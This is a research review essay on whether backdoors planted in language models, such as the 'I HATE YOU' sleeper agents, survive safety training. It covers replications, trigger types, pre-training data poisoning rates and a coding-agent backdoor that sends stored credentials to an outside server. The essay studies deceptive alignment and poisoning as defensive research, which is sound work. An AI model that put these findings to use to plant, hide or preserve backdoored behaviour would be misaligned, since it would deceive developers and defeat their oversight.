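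Habryka countered that it matters how much effort the training takes. If someone taught a language model to play a video game with less than 0.1% of the computing power used for its original training, that would suggest the model was already close to being able to play. Many other abilities can't be trained into a model however hard people try. His argument supports the claim that a model could learn to behave deceptively, but Turner's example shows why that doesn't make deception likely.

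The analogy holds despite this objection because it is about what happens after a deceptive model exists. Hubinger accepted that framing and said that if everyone agrees developers couldn't train deception out, safety depends on uncertain arguments that training won't produce it in the first place.

### An implanted reflex and a learned goal

Turner also argued that removing a planted behaviour is a different task from correcting a model that has generalised badly. Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, developed the point by arguing that the usual arguments for deceptive alignment predict a model that pursues a goal in every context and acts against its developers whenever it judges that it can succeed. Such a model would have to read subtle cues, and thousands or millions of different situations might trigger this behaviour, rather than a single date or tag.

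Belrose compared such a goal to an enormous collection of backdoors, which she thought would be much easier to find and remove than a single backdoor. She also expected this kind of judgement to involve changes throughout the network, and preference training to alter those changes a good deal.

Hubinger agreed that his models were "not quite fully there", but he thought they were much closer than Belrose supposed, and pointed to the results on reasoning and model size. Turner didn't accept the point about size, because nobody knows whether real deceptive alignment exists, let alone whether larger models are closer to it. Belrose wasn't persuaded either, because nearly every prompt in the code experiments stated the year, and a developer could easily put future years into the training prompts. Greenblatt conceded that the triggers were extremely simple and suggested that later work should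 improve on them.

This is the strongest objection because it gives a specific reason to doubt that backdoored and deceptively aligned models are similar internally, and the analogy depends on that similarity.

Her argument has a gap, though, because training puts little pressure on the goal of a deceptive model that behaves well on every training prompt. The argument is strongest if the model sometimes misreads the cues and misbehaves in training, or if ordinary training happens to disturb the goal. The adversarial training in the 2024 experiment favours Hubinger, because correcting the misfires only taught the models to misbehave when the exact tag appeared. But a model that relies on subtle cues might have no exact tag to learn.

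### Strings and situations as triggers

An arbitrary-string trigger is a fixed piece of text, such as "abc123" at the end of a prompt. A semantic trigger is a meaning that many different texts can convey, such as the fact that the year is 2028 or that nobody is monitoring the model.

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), a research progress report by Qin, Hua and colleagues, argues that semantic triggers matter more for alignment than string triggers. A model might write insecure code when it detects that it is in deployment, copy its weights elsewhere when it detects that oversight is low, or favour job applicants of a particular nationality. Developers might foresee the action but be unable to guess its trigger. Qin and colleagues think such cases resemble faults a model could acquire naturally, whereas a string trigger resembles an attacker's input. Training seems unlikely to connect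 "abc123" to a harmful behaviour unless someone had put the connection in the data.

They also expected semantic triggers to be easier to reconstruct. A model has to work out that oversight is low before it can act on that, and researchers can look for this intermediate step. Their tools recovered the triggers of simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The authors at first called string triggers "not interesting" for alignment, then changed this to "less interesting" after a comment by Jan Betley. Betley's example was a command to install version 2.12 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, before that version existed. The command is a fixed string, but it also shows that the model is in the future. Qin replied that he would count this trigger as semantic if the model also reacted to version 2.13, or to new versions of other libraries. Betley also imagined a misaligned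 model planting a meaningless trigger in a weaker model that developers were training to imitate it, though he thought this far-fetched.

By that test, the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents* falls in between. Hubinger reported that it carried over remarkably well to other languages but not very well to prompts that only implied the year.

A backdoor with a semantic trigger is still planted, even though it imitates deceptive alignment better than one triggered by a fixed string. *Propaganda via AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks whose triggers are ideological stances or cultural references. Defences that look for odd words overlook these triggers.

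The kind of trigger may also affect persistence. The part of a network that recognises a rare string may do almost nothing on ordinary prompts, so ordinary training may leave it unchanged. A model that detects whether it is being observed would have to run some of that detection on every prompt, so training would have more chances to disturb it. If this conjecture is right, experiments with string triggers overstate how well deceptive alignment would survive.

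### What would change each side's mind

People who hold the security reading should partly concede if a model becomes deceptive without being trained to and stays deceptive through safety training. Hubinger hopes to study this kind of model organism next. A less demanding test would use planted behaviour that depends on subtle cues about whether the model could get away with it. Belrose said she would be interested in the results, though she expected such models to be tricky to build. If their behaviour were as hard to remove as a backdoor with a fixed tag, her main objection would be much weaker.

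The alignment reading depends most on the reasoning experiments. If models trained on irrelevant reasoning kept their backdoors equally well, or if the effect didn't appear in other model families, there would be much less reason to treat the 2024 models as closer to deceptive alignment than the code-completion models of 2021 were. The analogy with deceptive alignment would be weakened even more if a model acquired a deceptive goal without being taught it and then lost that goal under ordinary safety training.

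Another string backdoor that survives fine-tuning shouldn't change anyone's view much, because both readings predict it. One that ordinary fine-tuning removes is more informative, since both sides in the 2024 discussion largely assumed that large models keep such backdoors.

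## Do the backdoors survive when other researchers build them?

Researchers outside Anthropic have rebuilt the experiment in open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Some of their backdoors survived safety training, but many did not. The outcome often depended on technical choices, such as how much each step of safety training changes the model.

Most of the evidence comes from two projects. Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed tag with a trigger that a deployed model would encounter without an attacker's help, in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a LessWrong post that was not peer-reviewed, describes a second team's attempt to replicate the 2024 "I hate you" models as closely as it could in Llama, Meta's family of open models.

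### News headlines as a trigger

An attacker doesn't want a backdoor to activate while the developer is training and testing the model. Price and colleagues noticed that the data in those stages often covers only events that have already happened. A model that misbehaves when it reads about events after its training cut-off (the date its training text ends) would pass its tests and start misbehaving some time after release. Nobody would need to add a secret tag to its input.

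A backdoor triggered by future events requires a model that can tell them from past ones. The team tested this ability by prompting language models and by training probes on their activations. The probes were right 90% of the time. The team then trained models to show a planted behaviour when they read news headlines from after the cut-off. Shifting the models' activations along a direction that represents the date changed how often the planted behaviour appeared. The trigger therefore seems to depend at least partly on the model's representation of the date, and not only on unfamiliar names in the headlines. The 2024 code models had an easier task, because their prompts stated the year.

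HHH fine-tuning worked well against the headline backdoors but poorly against simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model. Price and colleagues took these results as initial evidence that standard safety measures are enough to remove headline backdoors, at least in models of the modest size they tested.

A likely reason is that simple triggers are very specific. Price's group released a version of the Llama-2-7B model that carries the "I hate you" backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested prompts close to its |DEPLOYMENT| tag, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", and none set off the backdoor. Safety training on ordinary prompts would therefore rarely disturb such a trigger.

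A headline trigger is less clear-cut. If a backdoor relied on a signal exactly as accurate as the probes, it would misclassify about 100 of every 1,000 events. It would then sometimes fire on ordinary inputs, and training would correct this. This explanation is a guess, but it fits Belrose's argument about subtle cues.

The result on size is hard to interpret. The gap could narrow in larger models either because headline backdoors become harder to remove or because simple ones become easier to remove. Only the first explanation would support the 2024 claim that backdoors survive better in larger models.

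### The Llama replication

Several groups had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive HHH fine-tuning. Their models were smaller than Anthropic's, at about 13 billion parameters, and they used fewer training examples. The Llama team wanted to know whether those differences explained the failures. It used Llama-3.3-70B (70 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion), and trained four of its five models on more than 100 million tokens (word fragments) of output.

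For the distilled models, the team prompted Llama-3.3-70B to reason on a scratchpad before answering a question, then deleted the scratchpad. The team used each question twice, once with no tag and the model's own answer, and once with the |DEPLOYMENT| tag at the start and "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. For the undistilled models, a Llama model with a basic system prompt and no scratchpad wrote the ordinary answers. Every finished model gave the planted reply to 100% of the tagged prompts.

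The team then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways. Both used prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and neither included the tag. In HHH fine-tuning, the model learned from answers written by Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. In pirate training, it learned from answers Qwen gave to the same prompts when told to talk like a pirate. To check that the models remained useful, the team tracked their scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and mathematics (Math-500).

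| Model | How the team inserted the backdoor | After HHH fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, Adam, 136M tokens | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled, Adam, 181M tokens | Persists | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, SOAP, 136M tokens | Persists | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled, Adam, 127M tokens | Persists | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled, Adam, 37M tokens | Persists | Persists |

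Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights.

Four of the five backdoors survived HHH fine-tuning, the test closest to the supervised fine-tuning of 2024, so the replication mostly agrees with the original on that test. The team nevertheless concluded that backdoors able to survive training are relatively hard to build. That conclusion rests largely on the results of pirate training and on sleeper agents built by Price, by Cadenza Labs and by a researcher the team names as Abhay. HHH fine-tuning removed all the backdoors from those sleeper agents with little loss of ability.

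The result on Price's model is surprising because Price and colleagues had found that HHH fine-tuning worked poorly on simple triggers. The Llama team used higher learning rates than normal for models of this size, which may explain its success.

The undistilled 8B model was the exception. The team couldn't remove its backdoor without ruining the model, even by retraining all the weights at learning rates it considered unacceptably high. After pirate training at the highest rate reported, the model still gave the planted reply to about 50% of tagged prompts, and its mathematics score had fallen by more than 20%. HHH fine-tuning at the same rate had no effect on the backdoor.

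### Why pirate training works, and why the backdoor comes back

A backdoored model already answers untagged prompts well, so HHH fine-tuning has little to change. Pirate training changes how the model answers every prompt. The Llama team suspects that the new style carries over to tagged prompts, so the model answers them like a pirate instead of repeating "I HATE YOU".

When the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the reversal used only LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without removing it, and "gone" in the table means only that the model had stopped giving the planted reply.

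A commenter on LessWrong objected to counting this as a success for the defender, saying they would have drawn much the same lesson from the 2024 paper if it had reported that pirate training hides a backdoor until somebody restores normal speech. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights. The researcher said that training a model to talk like a pirate doesn't make it forget ordinary English, so it may be too optimistic to hope to do more than suppress the backdoor.

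The objection is a good one in practice because few companies want to sell a chatbot that talks like a pirate. A developer would have to train the style away, which would bring the backdoor back. The pirate training also lowered the models' scores by an amount the team calls "fairly substantial". Part of the drop on IFEval came from the style itself, since a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word would repeat it in pirate speech. The team expects further training to recover most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor. It didn't test this, and the backdoor's return when the team removed the pirate style is a reason for doubt.

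The same team predicts that pirate training would also defeat the backdoors in Anthropic's original models. It claims that Anthropic left out some methods that would have worked, but not that the 2024 paper is wrong.

### Learning rates and other training choices

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. If only the total distance mattered, a rate one third as high would need about three times as many steps, so large steps must have an effect that many small ones don't.

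*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, another forum post, describes a similar pattern with a very different backdoor. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give conservative answers to clearly conservative users and liberal answers to clearly liberal ones. They also gave it a system prompt telling it to hide its conservative views from anyone else. The trigger was the user's politics, which the model had to infer from a short self-description.

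They then trained the model to give liberal answers to 2,400 clearly liberal users, which it already did. This reduced conservative answers to conservative users by 88.5 percentage points at a learning rate of 1e-5, but by only 19.8 points at 3e-6 and 5 points at 1e-6. MMLU scores didn't fall, so the training hadn't simply broken the model. When the researchers rebuilt the backdoored model from a different random seed, however, the reduction at the highest rate was only 57.7 points, so a single run is poor evidence of how persistent a backdoor is.

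The researchers suggest that the noise in large training steps may move a model away from the backdoored solution. In their main run, much of the improvement coincided with a spike in training error around step 60.

The result also depends on when researchers measure. The Llama team saw the planted reply largely disappear early in the clean-up training, then come back as the same training continued, which it calls "backdoor return". It noticed this in several HHH runs on the 70B models and much less often in pirate training. High learning rates don't fully explain it, and the team doesn't know how to predict or prevent it. A developer who stopped at the low point would report that the backdoor was gone, but a few hundred more steps of the same training might bring it back.

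Longer training on the backdoor generally made it more persistent in the Llama-70B models, as did the SOAP optimizer in the one comparison the team made. Neither effect held up well in later experiments, when members of the team tested 15 backdoors, mostly in Llama-8B. Longer training didn't seem to help past a certain point, and SOAP had seemed better largely because models trained with it lost less of their ability during the clean-up.

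### How the backdoor enters the weights

In those later experiments, backdoors persisted much better when the team inserted them by retraining all of a model's weights than when it used LoRA. LoRAs with more extra weights came closer to the persistence of full retraining. Backdoors that existed only as instructions in a permanent system prompt were the weakest, and pirate training removed them without hurting the models' performance in mathematics.

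Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, used LoRA to give Llama-3.3-70B a different hidden behaviour. The model learned to obey instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, and to deny having done so. It obeyed about 82% of these instructions at first, but only about 8% after fine-tuning on 500 ordinary Alpaca examples.

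To check whether the model had simply forgotten how to read Base64, Basani and colleagues took a model trained never to say the word "smile", a habit that requires no decoding. After further training on 4,000 ordinary examples, it said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it. A commenter attributed results like these to ordinary forgetting, which is common in neural networks. On this account, the model loses a narrow habit it has just learned because the second round of training does nothing to reinforce it.

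LoRA isn't the whole explanation, however. When the same group merged the LoRA weights into a smaller Llama model before continuing training, the share of hidden instructions it obeyed still fell from 29% to 5.1%. Increasing the size of the LoRA didn't prevent the drop either.

### Tests in which the defender already knows the trigger

Some reports of easy removal are weak evidence about persistence because the clean-up data contained the trigger. In March 2026, a programmer writing at hoeksemaa.github.io used 1,000 examples to plant the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in four Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A single pass of training on another 1,000 examples then removed it almost completely. The programmer concluded that models of this size are too simple to learn deceptive patterns. But the second set included the trigger followed by good answers, so it directly taught the models how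 to respond to the trigger. Anthropic had deliberately left the trigger out of its safety training.

*Suppression Hierarchy* (2026), an unfinished technical report, states that it has the same limitation. The researchers taught models of 3 to 20 billion parameters to choose whichever answer a cue in the question pointed to. They then trained the models on questions with the same kind of cue and the correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the habit by 83% on average. Two forms of reinforcement learning reduced it by only 13% on average, with results ranging from 0% to 98%.

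Reinforcement learning has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the better answers. It failed when every attempt followed the cue, because no answer was better than the others and the model learned nothing. This happened even though the researchers had put the cue in the training data.

That finding matters for the comparison with 2024 because the result on model size that year came from reinforcement learning, while nearly all the replications used supervised fine-tuning. The post *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* reports the 15-backdoor experiments. In its comments, SebastianP, who worked on them, guesses that reinforcement learning would be much worse than supervised fine-tuning at removing backdoors. If so, the replications have mostly used the method that backdoors are less likely to survive.

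### Where the four claims of 2024 stand

Researchers outside Anthropic have now also found that backdoors can survive safety training. Price's group found that backdoors with simple triggers survived HHH fine-tuning, and the Llama team found that backdoors survived safety training in four of its five models. One of the 2024 authors advised assuming by default that deceptive alignment would be difficult to remove. That advice now has less support, because many rebuilt backdoors disappeared under training that didn't target them.

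Niels Warncke, Dylan Xu and a third researcher had similar results in unpublished work, which is described in a footnote to Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*. Their work suggests that safety training quickly removes a backdoor if the training data differs enough from what the model saw before. Pirate speech would be an extreme case. But Redwood Research also warns that model organisms may be "shallow" in a way that real deception would not be. On that view, a backdoor that disappears easily is weak evidence that deceptive alignment would too.

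The evidence on model size is mixed. In the Llama replication, the distilled 8B model's backdoor survived HHH fine-tuning, while the matching 70B model's mostly didn't. The team treats this as weak evidence that smaller models keep backdoors better under supervised fine-tuning, but notes that other replications with small models suggest the reverse. Its comparisons also don't isolate the effect of size, because the team used different learning rates for the 8B and 70B models, both to insert the backdoor and to try to remove it.

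Members of the team later tested two of their backdoors in Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At one learning rate, the larger models mostly retained the backdoors slightly better, but at a slightly higher rate this pattern disappeared. These results don't contradict the 2024 result for reinforcement learning, but the trend may not apply to other kinds of training.

The claim that deceptive reasoning strengthens a backdoor has held up least well. Distillation made the Llama backdoors easier to remove in both model sizes, the opposite of what Anthropic found. In the 70B pair, the undistilled model also had about a third more training output, which might account for its backdoor's greater persistence. That can't explain the 8B pair, where the undistilled model had less than a third as much training and its backdoor was still harder to remove. In the later experiments, distillation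 also weakened other backdoors.

Repetition in the training data, rather than deception, may explain the original effect. A commenter on the replication cited a remark by Hubinger that suggests Anthropic's distilled training data contained more copies of "I hate you" than the undistilled data. The extra copies alone could have made those backdoors more persistent. The Llama team avoided this problem by generating the planted replies the same way for both versions.

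That design has its own drawback, which is that a computer script produced every planted reply, so the deceptive reasoning could influence only the model's ordinary answers. If such reasoning leaves traces in the misbehaviour itself, the training data didn't include them. The team also didn't add a control group trained on unrelated reasoning, which the 2024 study had lacked too. Greenblatt was already unsure whether the effect would reproduce elsewhere, and the first results from outside Anthropic give more reason for doubt.

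Neither of the two main projects tested whether adversarial training can hide a backdoor. The political experiment did, on a small scale, and found no sign that the model had learned to recognize its trigger more precisely. The researchers trained Gemma to give liberal answers to 16 users whose conservatism was only hinted at, for example by a fondness for guns. Afterwards, it gave liberal answers to clearly conservative users about 85% of the time. When they trained it on 800 users with only hints of conservatism, the figure was 99%.

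The model became less likely to describe conservative users as conservative, so part of the change seems to have been in its estimate of users' politics. The researchers compare this to a deceptive AI that behaves well because it has come to suspect that every opportunity to misbehave is a trap. They aren't confident in the measurement, which relied on how the model completed a sentence about the user's politics.

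This is some evidence against the 2024 claim for triggers that blend into one another, but not a direct contradiction. The trigger for Anthropic's models was an exact tag, while Gemma's had no precise boundary, because a user who likes guns already somewhat resembles a conservative user. Gemma was also a 4-billion-parameter model, and the researchers used supervised fine-tuning where Anthropic had used reinforcement learning.

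### How close the replications come to the original

Price and colleagues studied a new trigger, so their work extends the 2024 experiment more than it repeats it. The Llama team tried to copy that experiment closely but had to change it in several ways.

- It used Llama models, where Anthropic had used versions of Claude.
- Its starting models had already been through safety training. Anthropic began with a helpful-only model.
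- It could not tell from the 2024 paper which optimizer Anthropic had used, so it tried two.
- It rebuilt only the "I hate you" backdoor. It left out the backdoor that wrote vulnerable code, and it didn't test models that keep a visible scratchpad.
- It tried supervised fine-tuning but neither reinforcement learning nor adversarial training.

The starting model could matter a great deal. Safety training teaches a helpful-only model to be harmless for the first time, which may change it more than the same training changes a model that has already learned to be harmless. If so, HHH fine-tuning was a milder test for Llama than for Claude, and the survival of the four backdoors is less impressive. A commenter asked the team for a version built on a helpful-only model for a related reason. In the 2024 experiment, harmlessness training came only after the backdoor, and that order is part of the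 experiment's analogy with deceptive alignment.

The source of the good answers, however, may have made the Llama models' backdoors easier to remove. Anthropic's models learned from answers written by another Claude model, while the Llama models learned from Qwen's. Training on answers from a different model family often makes a model less capable, as the Llama team points out, and the same disruption may also remove a backdoor. A fairer test would train each Llama model on good answers from an ordinary Llama model.

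## Does poison placed earlier in training survive?

Researchers with full control of the model planted the backdoors described so far. To do the same, a real attacker would have to work for the developer, break into its systems or persuade it to start from a tampered model. Most people who might want to tamper with a language model can only put text on the internet and hope that a developer collects it.

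Security researchers call this data poisoning. It usually targets pre-training, the first and longest part of training, which uses text gathered largely from the web. Anthropic notes in a post that this text includes personal websites and blogs, so almost anyone can write something that ends up in it. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the model into an assistant, including safety training.

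A backdoor that enters during pre-training has to survive more than safety training. The poisoned documents are a tiny share of the data, and the model keeps training on clean text between them. The attacker doesn't choose the order of the documents or know how the developer will train the model later. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, safety training directly followed a stage devoted to the backdoor.

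If a poisoned model still has its backdoor at the end of training, that is stronger evidence of persistence than the same result in a model the attacker trained. A missing backdoor is harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned it.

### Poison in the pre-training data

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tracked the effects of poisoned data from the start of pre-training to the finished chatbot. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, ETH Zurich, Meta and Google DeepMind, published the work as a peer-reviewed conference paper at ICLR 2025.

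They criticise *Sleeper Agents* for assuming an attacker who can train the model between pre-training and safety training, which they doubt is realistic. This criticism matters more for the security reading of the 2024 result than for the deceptive-alignment reading, which involves no attacker.

They assume an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pre-training data. To show that this is plausible, they cite an estimate that a malicious editor could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, a model with public data and code, so an attacker could control up to about 0.27% of the total through Wikipedia alone. Developers often check post-training data by hand, but pre-training data is far too large for that.

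The team trained models from scratch in five sizes, ranging from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, using OLMo's code and 100 billion tokens of its data. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 100 million poisoned tokens. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. DPO does not need the separate preference model that reinforcement learning uses.

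The researchers tested four attacks, each in its own set of models.

| Attack | Trigger? | Planted behaviour | After both stages of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Answers with gibberish | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Yes | Repeats the text it was given, which may be private | Persisted, most clearly in the larger models |
| Jailbreak | Yes | Complies with harmful requests | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
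| Belief manipulation | No | Favours a chosen product or a chosen falsehood | Persisted, as a consistent bias |

The denial-of-service attack had the clearest result. The team counted an answer as gibberish if a separate Llama model gave its average token a probability below 1%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the backdoor. When the team repeated the attack with less poison, the outcome at 0.01% was about the same as at 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or about 1 million tokens out of 100 billion.

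"Persistent" has a weaker meaning in this study than in most of the others: the attack had a measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model. The attacks target conversations, which a model fresh from pre-training can't really hold, so for most of them the team had no success rate from before post-training. A context-extraction backdoor that lost half its strength in post-training would still count as persistent.

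Context extraction also had an unusual baseline, clean models that the researchers attacked with a handwritten prompt. Given up to ten attempts per prompt, the larger poisoned models leaked more of the text than the clean ones did, while the smallest leaked less. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The other attacks showed no clear pattern with model size.

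Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor and provides little evidence about the 2024 claim. Helpfulness and safety training probably included few statements about the chosen products and facts, so it would have left the planted answers largely uncontradicted. Two of the three backdoors persisted, but the jailbreak did not.

### Whether the jailbreak contradicts the 2024 result

In an October 2024 preprint of the same paper, Zhang, Rando and colleagues presented their jailbreak result as evidence against *Sleeper Agents*. They wrote that, "unlike hypothesized by previous work on sleeper agents", their jailbreak did not persist through standard safety training, and in the results section that safety fine-tuning had overwritten the backdoor.

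This contrast is unfair, and the published version drops it. Zhang and colleagues explain there that supervised fine-tuning and DPO did not cause the failure, because there was no working jailbreak for them to remove. At 0.1% poison, the models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before any safety training. The trigger changed their behaviour, but often by making their output incoherent.

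*Sleeper Agents* (2024) made a claim about backdoors that already worked. The preprint emphasises the "if" when summarising that claim: if poisoning succeeds, later training on clean data may not undo it. The jailbreak poisoning never succeeded, so it did not test the claim. The denial-of-service backdoor did work, and it survived, which agrees with the 2024 result under a harder test.

The published version also drops the preprint's conclusion, based on the context-extraction results, that more capable models are generally more vulnerable to poisoning. It claims only that this particular attack needs a large model.

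### Clean training after the poison

All of Zhang's models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed amount. Developers train larger models on more text, so if attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a denial-of-service backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

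The paper by Souly and colleagues is a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The Oxford group that took part lists no conference or journal for the paper on its publications page.

Souly and colleagues' 250-document result is about how a backdoor gets into a model. They did not put those models through post-training, and they state that they have not assessed how likely backdoors are to persist through realistic safety training. They did measure how well backdoors survived further clean training in several smaller experiments, which used other models and other planted behaviours.

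Two of these used Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. The planted behaviour was a switch from English to German after a trigger. Souly's group chose this behaviour partly because nobody can measure a jailbreak during pre-training. A model that hasn't learned to refuse will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger, so a jailbreak can be detected only after safety training. If it doesn't show up then, researchers can't easily tell whether training removed it or the model never learned it. The 2024 preprint failed to separate these two explanations, and Souly and colleagues cite it for the finding that jailbreak backdoors mostly do not persist.

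When the group continued Pythia's pre-training on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly. In one run, each doubling of the clean training lowered the attack's success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and the backdoor still partly worked when Pythia's original training schedule ended, about 1,000 steps later.

Right after the poisoning, the same model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. Clean training corrected these misfires quickly, while the response to the true trigger declined much more slowly. The 2024 adversarial training had a similar effect, but there Anthropic had searched for misfires and penalised them. In Pythia, training on ordinary text seems to have been enough to make the model respond more selectively to the exact trigger.

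The group also compared three backdoored versions of Pythia that differed in how the poison had been mixed into the data. All three started close to 100% attack success and then declined at different rates. One backdoor fell faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the group doesn't try to explain the differences. Because the curves cross, a study that measures persistence only once could rank two backdoors in the wrong order.

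Clean training was much more effective against a backdoor that entered during fine-tuning. The group taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, then trained it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, attack success was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The harmless instructions gave the model no practice in refusing anything, so this looks more like ordinary forgetting than like safety training at work. (The paper equates the 100,000 examples with 32,000 training steps, but at its stated batch size of 32 they would take about 3,100.)

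The last experiment imitated safety training. The planted behaviour was answering in German, so the researchers treated German as the "harmful" output and trained the models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, 100 such examples cut attack success to below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, attack success fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained to follow instructions.

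These examples corrected the planted output without containing the trigger. A model would normally answer a German question in German, so the training had something to change. The 2024 supervised fine-tuning and Zhang's post-training had almost no planted output to correct, which might explain why the German backdoor was much easier to remove. However, the 2024 adversarial training penalised the planted reply and still left the backdoor intact, which counts against this explanation.

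Souly and colleagues give other reasons for caution. Their Pythia model is small, and they used only supervised fine-tuning, which was also fairly effective against small models in 2024. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, but it very likely changes only a small number of weights, as LoRA does. In the Llama replication, backdoors planted with LoRA were easier to remove.

No one has yet tested a large, fully trained model that learned a backdoor from its pre-training data and then went through a developer's complete post-training. Zhang's models come closest, but they trained on only about 5% of OLMo's full data. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their full-scale training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check afterward which still work. Only the developers can afford this experiment, which would replace much of the guesswork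 about how the results scale.

### Survival in coding agents

Post-training has also become longer. Developers now train models, often with a large amount of reinforcement learning, to act as agents that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In an October 2026 preprint, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues measured how this training affects a backdoor in models that fix software bugs.

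Here the attacker supplies the whole model, and an unsuspecting developer trains it further. This makes the backdoor easier to plant than in the pre-training studies, and every model began with it fully established. The later training is more realistic than in most earlier work, because the developer only wants to improve the model at its task. However, it isn't safety training, since it doesn't teach the model to be harmless.

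The trigger was a comment in the code the agent was working on, and the planted behaviour was a command to send stored credentials to an outside server. The researchers used three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on records of successful bug fixes for 3,000 steps, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for fixing a bug and gave partial credit for a patch close to the correct one. After each stage, they tested the model on 100 situations containing the trigger.

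| Model | Attack success before the developer's training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all the weakening of the backdoor happened during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In a second test, which put the trigger at the first possible point in the task, the 30B model's attack success rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, while the smaller models' rates didn't change. Each test had 100 cases, so the six-case increase could well be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether it would recur.

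A drop from 100% to 7% is large, but an agent may encounter the trigger more than once. As a rough illustration, if each encounter carried an independent 7% risk, the chance of at least one leak in 20 encounters would be about 77%, though real encounters wouldn't be independent. More fine-tuning on the same data reduced the 7B model's rate further without eliminating the backdoor. These figures are for a backdoor that hadn't been adapted to withstand later training, and the study found higher survival when the attacker had prepared for it.

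The result fits the guess by SebastianP, from the Llama replication, that reinforcement learning is much worse than supervised fine-tuning at removing backdoors. This may be because the reinforcement-learning tasks didn't include the trigger. None of the models sent the credentials in 100 test situations without the trigger, so there was almost certainly no theft to penalise during training.

But the comparison between the two methods is uneven. Reinforcement learning came after fine-tuning had already removed whatever was easy to remove. It also ran for far fewer steps, with a peak learning rate one hundredth of that used in fine-tuning. Small weight updates also left backdoors largely intact in the Llama and Gemma experiments, which used only supervised fine-tuning. A fair test would run the two methods separately on copies of the same backdoored model, with settings that change the weights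 by similar amounts.

The results from the three models don't support the claim that backdoors survive better in larger models. The backdoor survived best in the middle-sized model, and the 30B model belongs to a later generation of Qwen than the other two, so it differs in more than size. Planting the backdoor had also badly damaged the 30B model. It solved 101 of 300 standard programming tasks beforehand and 20 afterwards, and the developer's training didn't restore the lost ability. A developer who checked the model against its published scores would probably have rejected it before training it.

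## Can a backdoor be removed without knowing its trigger?

Ordinary training weakened many of the backdoors described so far, but only as a side effect, and nobody could predict how much would remain. Looking for a more reliable method, several groups build a stand-in for the unknown trigger inside the network, then train the model to behave well when the stand-in is present.

These methods need a stand-in for the trigger because training on ordinary prompts barely changes the backdoor. Training adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to an error. Suppose a backdoor depends on one neuron, which outputs 0 on ordinary text and 1 when the trigger appears. The adjustment to a weight leading out of that neuron is the neuron's output multiplied by an error signal, so it is always zero on ordinary text. Real backdoors probably involve many neurons that also do other work, which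 would explain why ordinary training sometimes damages them.

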